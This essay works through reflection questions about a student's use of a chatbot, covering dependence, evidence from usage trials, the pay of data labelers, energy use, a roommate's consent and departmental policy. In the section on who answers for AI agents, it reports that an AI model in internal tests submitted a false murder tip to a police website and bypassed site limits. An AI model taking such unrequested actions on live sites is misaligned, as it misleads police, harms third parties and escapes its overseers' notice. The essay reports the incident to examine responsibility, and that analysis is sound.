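A user will find it easier to say whether she can imagine life without the chatbot (question 18) after going without it for a week or two. The break would also help her answer the questions about what she notices and ignores (9 and 10) and how she divides her time (19).

She should begin by recording an ordinary week, including the hours she spends on coursework and the number of people she talks to face to face. During the break, she can write down each moment when she reaches for the chatbot and what came just before. If it was usually a blank page, she depends on the chatbot to get started. If it was usually an awkward silence with her roommate, she has been using the chatbot to avoid something. She may also notice which passages in the reading she doesn't understand, now that she can't rely on a summary.

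Missing a chatbot when it's unavailable isn't enough to condemn it, since a diabetic would also miss an insulin pump. Illich's test, whether the user can still do the work without the tool, is more useful. It would be normal for her first essay without the chatbot to be slow. If she can't write one at all, and could a year ago, she has lost an ability.

One week is probably too short. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, the difference between the groups in time spent with other people kept growing over the two weeks. The groups differed in how competent and independent people felt only at the follow-up, two weeks after the break. The student may not need many more hours for her work. Zhao and colleagues found no significant change in working time, although they measured hours and not how much people got done.

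A break from a chatbot can't remove every effect. In *Do Not Resign From Life* (2026), Sacasas discusses an observation by the writer Marc Watkins that students can doubt the point of their skills without using AI, because they see it everywhere, among classmates and in advertisements. The student could give up her chatbot and still wonder why she is learning to write. Sacasas's list focuses on a person's own use, so it doesn't quite cover this.

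His answer to such students is that machines can fly faster than a swallow-tailed kite, but the bird has no reason to stop flying. People should likewise think and write because doing so makes them happy, whatever machines can do. This argument is persuasive for activities people value for their own sake, but it offers less to a student who is learning to write because she hopes to be paid for it.

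### When self-observation fails

Nearly everything in the student's record depends on her judging herself correctly, and people can badly misjudge what a tool does for them. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, ran a trial in 2025 with 16 experienced programmers and 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well. METR randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed the cut had been 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

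METR later ran a follow-up with newer tools. In February 2026 it estimated that programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less. Both estimates were consistent with no effect. METR also considered the figures unreliable, partly because many programmers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. That reluctance helps answer question 18. AI tools have improved a lot since early 2025, so the slowdown has probably gone. But the programmers had misjudged how long their own work had just taken, and better software doesn't make people better at judging that.

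Self-observation was more accurate in the trial by Shen and Tamkin. The programmers who had used AI rated their own learning lower than the others did, and they had in fact learned less. Some wrote that they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. However, the programmers gave their ratings after the quiz, which may have shown them what they didn't know. The student can get the same help by closing the chatbot and testing herself before she decides how much she has learned.

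Some of her questions need this kind of check more than others. She is the best person to answer questions 17, 22 and 23, because they are about her own feelings and desires, although she may misjudge what caused them. Questions 8, 19 and 36 need a clock and a test, since it is easy to misjudge your own time and skill. Question 5 needs a count of the people she sees. Question 10 is the hardest for her to answer, because nobody can list the things they have failed to notice, so she would do better to ask her roommate.

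She could even copy METR's design by tossing a coin before each weekly problem set to decide whether to use the chatbot, timing herself, and answering a few questions from memory some days later. After ten or so problem sets, she would have a rough idea of how the chatbot affects her speed and learning, if the effects are large. The method wouldn't work for loneliness. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, the benefit of a break continued after the break ended, so her weeks without the chatbot would also affect her weeks with it. An effect of a tenth of a standard deviation would also be too small to distinguish from the ordinary ups and downs of a term, so for effects that small she has to rely on trials with hundreds of other people.

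## What a chatbot asks of other people and the earth

The student needs sources other than a diary for the remaining questions, because she can't learn from it who labeled her chatbot's training data or whether her roommate minds what she tells the chatbot about their quarrel.

### Labor, energy and water

Questions 11 to 13 concern what other people, other creatures and the earth had to provide before she could use the chatbot. Question 20 is whether the same resources could do more good elsewhere.

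Developers train chatbots partly on examples that paid workers have written, ranked or labeled. According to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, the training data for that model included material from data-labeling services, paid contractors and users who had opted in. A user can't learn from this description what the workers earned or what they had to read.

Some data workers sort violent and sexual material so that a model learns to avoid it. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya took home less than $2 an hour for labeling such text for OpenAI through a contractor called Sama. According to *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), the psychological effects of moderating violent and hateful content are still largely unrecognized and uncompensated. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026) studies those conditions using Europe's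 data protection law, which lets people ask a company for the information it holds about them. The researchers presumably used this law because they couldn't get the facts more directly.

Much of this evidence is about social media moderators, and conditions vary between contractors, so the student can't assume that the workers behind her chatbot face the worst of them. Going back to a social network wouldn't avoid the problem, because social networks need moderators too. Question 11 gives her a reason to prefer a company that publishes what its contractors pay their workers. It doesn't help her choose between her two uses, because both depend on the same workers.

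The student can estimate how much energy and water her prompts use. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 milliliters of water, about five drops. If she sends 30 such prompts a day, they use about 2.6 kilowatt-hours and 2.8 liters in a year. That is enough electricity to run a 2-kilowatt space heater for an hour and 20 minutes, and enough water for about 20 seconds in the shower.

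Google's energy figure includes cooling and idle machines but not the training of the model, and its water figure leaves out what power stations use. Long documents, and models that reason at length before they answer, can also use far more energy than the median prompt. But even if the true figure were ten times as high, a year of her prompts would use 26 kilowatt-hours, slightly less than an average American home uses in a day. The electricity therefore hardly matters for question 20. If she pays $20 a month for the chatbot, the $240 a year is a much larger resource, and she could probably put it to other uses.

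Data centers as a whole use far more electricity. The International Energy Agency estimated in April 2025 that they had used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected about 945 by 2030. At Google's figure, a billion people who each used a chatbot as much as the student does would account for 2.6 terawatt-hours a year. If that figure is anywhere near right, most of the growth must come from training, video, AI agents and ordinary computing rather than from text conversations like hers.

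It would be a mistake to conclude that the whole system is acceptable because her share of it is small. A factory that poisons a river may have a million customers, each responsible for a thimbleful. The burdens also fall unevenly, since a town that shares its groundwater with a data center has a problem in a dry summer that most users never see. And question 13 is in the past tense. Before she could type her first prompt, other people had to dig the mines, make the chips, put up the buildings and train the model, and those costs are the same whether she sends one prompt or 10,950. (Question 12 raises similar difficulties, because mines and power stations take land from animals and it is hard to work out one student's share.)

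It also doesn't follow that she must give up her chatbot if the system is unacceptable. Giving it up would save a few kilowatt-hours and leave the data centers where they are. Planners, regulators and large customers have much more power to change them.

### Who gains and who agreed

Question 16 is how the chatbot empowers the student, and at whose expense. She gains time and possibly better grades. The company gains her subscription, if she has one, and her habit of coming back. It also controls the service, so it can raise the price or withdraw the model while she is writing her thesis.

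If the teacher grades on a curve, a better mark for her means a worse one for somebody who wrote their own essay. Classmates lose less in courses without a curve. The chatbot can also make things fairer if it gives a student whose parents never went to university the kind of comments on a draft that others get at home.

The student's use of a chatbot makes more work for her teacher (29). He must judge whether she wrote her essays and invent assignments that a chatbot can't complete, which leaves him less time for comments. Honest classmates face a new limit (28), because a teacher who suspects some essays may ask all the students to prove they wrote theirs.

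The roommate has the strongest complaint. When the student types in what the roommate said, perhaps with her name and something about her health, the student gives a company information the roommate may have meant to keep private. Even if the company trains only on conversations from users who opt in, the student can opt in only for herself, and nobody has asked the roommate (38). The lack of consent doesn't rule out asking for advice, since people have always told friends about quarrels without permission, but telling a friend doesn't usually leave a written record on a company's servers. The student can fix most of this by leaving out the name and other identifying details, and by turning off training if the service allows it.

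Question 34 is whether the systems behind her use of the chatbot are just. Given what is known about the labelers' pay, she can't honestly answer with a plain yes.

### If every student did the same

Question 37 counts more heavily against having a chatbot write essays than any question about the earth does. If only one student in a 30-person history seminar has a chatbot draft her weekly 800 words on whether some war was just, she saves perhaps three hours, and the seminar goes on as before because the other 29 have thought about the question.

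If all 30 students have a chatbot write their essays, they save 90 hours a week between them. But the teacher reads 30 competent essays and can't tell from them who has misunderstood the reading. Few students come to the discussion with a view they can defend. Since the grades no longer distinguish between students, the teacher assesses them with a supervised exam instead, which the essays no longer prepare them for. A tired teacher might let a chatbot mark the essays as well, and then no person would have written or read them.

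The essays would probably also resemble one another. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers story ideas from a language model. Readers rated those stories better on average, but the stories were more alike than those by people who had no help. A writer who looked only at their own story would have seen that it was better, but not that it resembled the others.

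If all 30 students write down their own views before asking the chatbot for objections, the teacher gets 30 views that have already been challenged to some extent, and the discussion can start further along. So the prospect of everyone using the chatbot is a reason to stop having it write drafts, but not a reason to stop using it altogether.

The answer for the night-time talks is less clear. If everyone took their quarrels to a chatbot first, some people would calm down before they said something cruel. But the roommate would have a chatbot too, and each would arrive with advice based on their own side of the story. Friends would also get less practice at listening.

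### Who answers for an AI agent

So far the student has been able to read what the chatbot wrote before anyone else saw it. She may not get that chance if she uses an AI agent, a system that takes actions for her, such as sending email or filling in forms.

In *Beyond the Trolley Car*, on The Frailest Thing, Sacasas discusses the usual puzzle about self-driving cars: whether a car should hit one person to spare five. He thinks the puzzle is misleading because a human driver in such an emergency reacts without time to reason. He argues that people hand over moral responsibility to the car, not moral reasoning. A driver has to live with what happened, feel guilt and perhaps seek forgiveness, which a car cannot do. He doubts that responsibility survives when people and machines share an action, and thinks "distributed" responsibility is responsibility that people have put off or evaded.

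A July 2026 incident is a good test of this. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to generate example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18 the model filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips, indicating it might have information about a murder. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

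The tip went undetected for more than two months, partly because the spam filter that kept it from detectives also kept the police from noticing that a machine had sent it. No person at Anthropic had chosen the police site or written the tip, so probably nobody there had a particular reason to look for it. The company found out on September 28, 72 days later, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*. It told the police on October 7, according to CBS News, or October 8, according to Landymore. The police called the delay "unacceptable."

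The model can't be held responsible for the tip in any sense that would satisfy a grieving family, and no customer was involved, so responsibility falls on the people who let a model invent tasks on live websites and on the company that employs them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of unintended action, one of which is submitting a sensitive form on a real website when Claude "should not have." That wording puts the fault in the model's behavior. But a model that has to perform a sample task on a page with a tip form may well send a tip, so the design of the test seems at least as much to blame.

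Anthropic did answer for it to some extent. Its representatives met with police officials, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026). Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also cut live web access for internal evaluations and said it was changing its training. So Sacasas overstates his case. People can share an action without losing responsibility for it if one of them has the job of answering for the rest, as a ship's captain does. But he is right about the 72 days, when nobody could apologize or put anything right because nobody knew. The eventual answer also came from a company, which can't feel guilt.

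Suppose the student lets an agent manage her email, and it invents a death in the family to ask her teacher for an extension. She would be to blame, since she gave the agent her account and gained from the lie. Question 41 also covers whether she would feel better if nobody could hold her responsible. If she is relieved that she can say the AI wrote the email, she should take the task back. Question 39, on undoing the consequences, suggests that the agent may write drafts but only she should send them, because she can delete a draft but can't take back an email her teacher has read.

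In *AI Is Not Conscious, But It Is Becoming Our Unconscious*, an essay from June 2026, Sacasas argues more broadly that as people hand more tasks to agents, they create a layer of activity cut off from human judgment, much as unconscious forces can drive a person's behavior. He thinks these systems differ from earlier opaque ones because people start them in the course of ordinary life and the systems then act back on them. The Philadelphia tip is a good example, but it also shows a limit of the analogy, since the police found the tip in the website's records once they knew to look, whereas people can't look up their unconscious thoughts. Much of what agents do is unwatched but not hidden, and an organization can deal with that by paying somebody to read the records.

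In the same essay he calls the chatbot an "anti-therapist" that leads people away from self-knowledge and toward a soothing encounter. He gives no evidence for this, and the student can counter the effect by asking the chatbot to argue the roommate's side. But if he is right, other people are harmed too, because a student who goes to bed reassured that she did nothing wrong is unlikely to apologize in the morning. In the post about self-driving cars, Sacasas suggested asking what happens if a technology works exactly as it should. In this case, the chatbot might write a perfect apology and the roommate might accept it without the student ever thinking about what she did (40).

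### The political economy objection

Some critics would say the student is asking the wrong questions, because companies decide what to build and universities decide what to buy, so one person's reflections change nothing. In 2018 a reporter summarized the critic Evgeny Morozov as saying that debate over the ethics of AI had distracted people from its political economy. A former student of Albert Borgmann's made a related point in a comment on the essay about the unconscious. The commenter wrote that people should use their calmer moments to arrange their surroundings well, but that private firms are now putting language models into those surroundings without asking anyone.

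Sacasas has replied to this kind of objection at least twice on The Frailest Thing. In *Political Economy or Ethics of Technology?* (2018), he calls the choice false because nobody has reason to adopt a policy that isn't "right, good, or just." An essay from Santa Clara University makes much the same point, that people who talk about power, justice and rights are already talking about ethics. In *In Defense of Technology Ethics, Properly Understood*, Sacasas adds that law can't cover everything that matters morally, and that people have to do something about their own lives while they wait for better laws. He also suggests that technology may already have damaged a society's ability to pass such laws, though he leaves this as a question.

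The first reply works against anyone who wants to replace ethics with political economy, since calling a monopoly unjust is a moral judgment. It doesn't work against a critic who accepts this but says moral thinking should be about ownership and law instead of personal habits. Sacasas partly concedes the point when he calls the assumption that individual choices don't matter "not altogether wrong." His reply about waiting is better, because the student's essay is due on Friday regardless of what the legislature does.

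How much the student's own choice matters depends on the question. The critics are right that it matters little for energy, since her refusal would save 2.6 kilowatt-hours a year. They are wrong about the roommate, because no law will make the student apologize. Their argument is strongest when she is compelled to use a chatbot. If her course requires one, or a future employer checks how often staff use one, she could lose a grade or a job by refusing. Judging her as if she had chosen freely would then be unfair, and the people who made the rule should have to answer the questions.

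### Answering as a group

In his post "The Rhetorical 'We'", Sacasas writes that very few communities between the individual and the state can deliberate about a technology and direct its use. But a university department can do some of this, because it has a purpose and controls its own assignments. In a comment under one of his posts, he advised institutions to examine how new technology interacts with their stated aims.

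A history department could start with one course and write down what students should be able to do by the end. Students would answer the questions about habits and thinking (2, 8 and 36) anonymously, since few would tell a teacher that they no longer write their own essays. Teachers would answer question 29. The purchasing office would ask the chatbot company questions 11, 13 and 34, since the company is more likely to answer a university with 20,000 students than a single subscriber. The department could then decide on chatbot use for each assignment, offer an alternative to students who object to using a chatbot, and name someone responsible for the policy.

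Staff may be afraid to criticize software their manager has just bought, so a union or staff representative could collect their answers anonymously. Suppose an office wants an AI system to record and summarize its meetings. The answers to question 29 would show that clients have to accept the recording too, and the answers to question 10 would show that people may stop listening if they expect a summary. The office might then decide to record training sessions but not meetings about individual employees.

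### A decision for each use

The student should stop having the chatbot draft her coursework essays, but where the course allows it, she can ask it for objections to her own drafts and have it fill in routine forms. The main reasons are that having it draft essays displaces the practice the course is meant to give her (questions 8 and 21) and that the seminar would fail if everyone did it (question 37). She also couldn't properly answer for the essay if her teacher questioned her (question 41). The chatbot's electricity use did not affect this recommendation.

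She could reasonably decide otherwise for an assignment where writing isn't the point, or if a disability made it very hard for her to get words onto a page. A good result from her coin-toss trial would weaken the objection about practice, but not the one about the seminar.

She can keep the night-time talks, because the evidence that they damage relationships (5) is weak. But because of consent (38) and her duty to the person she lives with (40), she should leave out the roommate's name and private details, ask for the roommate's side of the story, and do the actual talking herself.

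She should stop if she goes two weeks discussing her roommate with the chatbot without raising the problem with the roommate, or if the roommate finds out and objects. If the quarrel turns into threats, she should go to someone at the university who can move one of them to another room.
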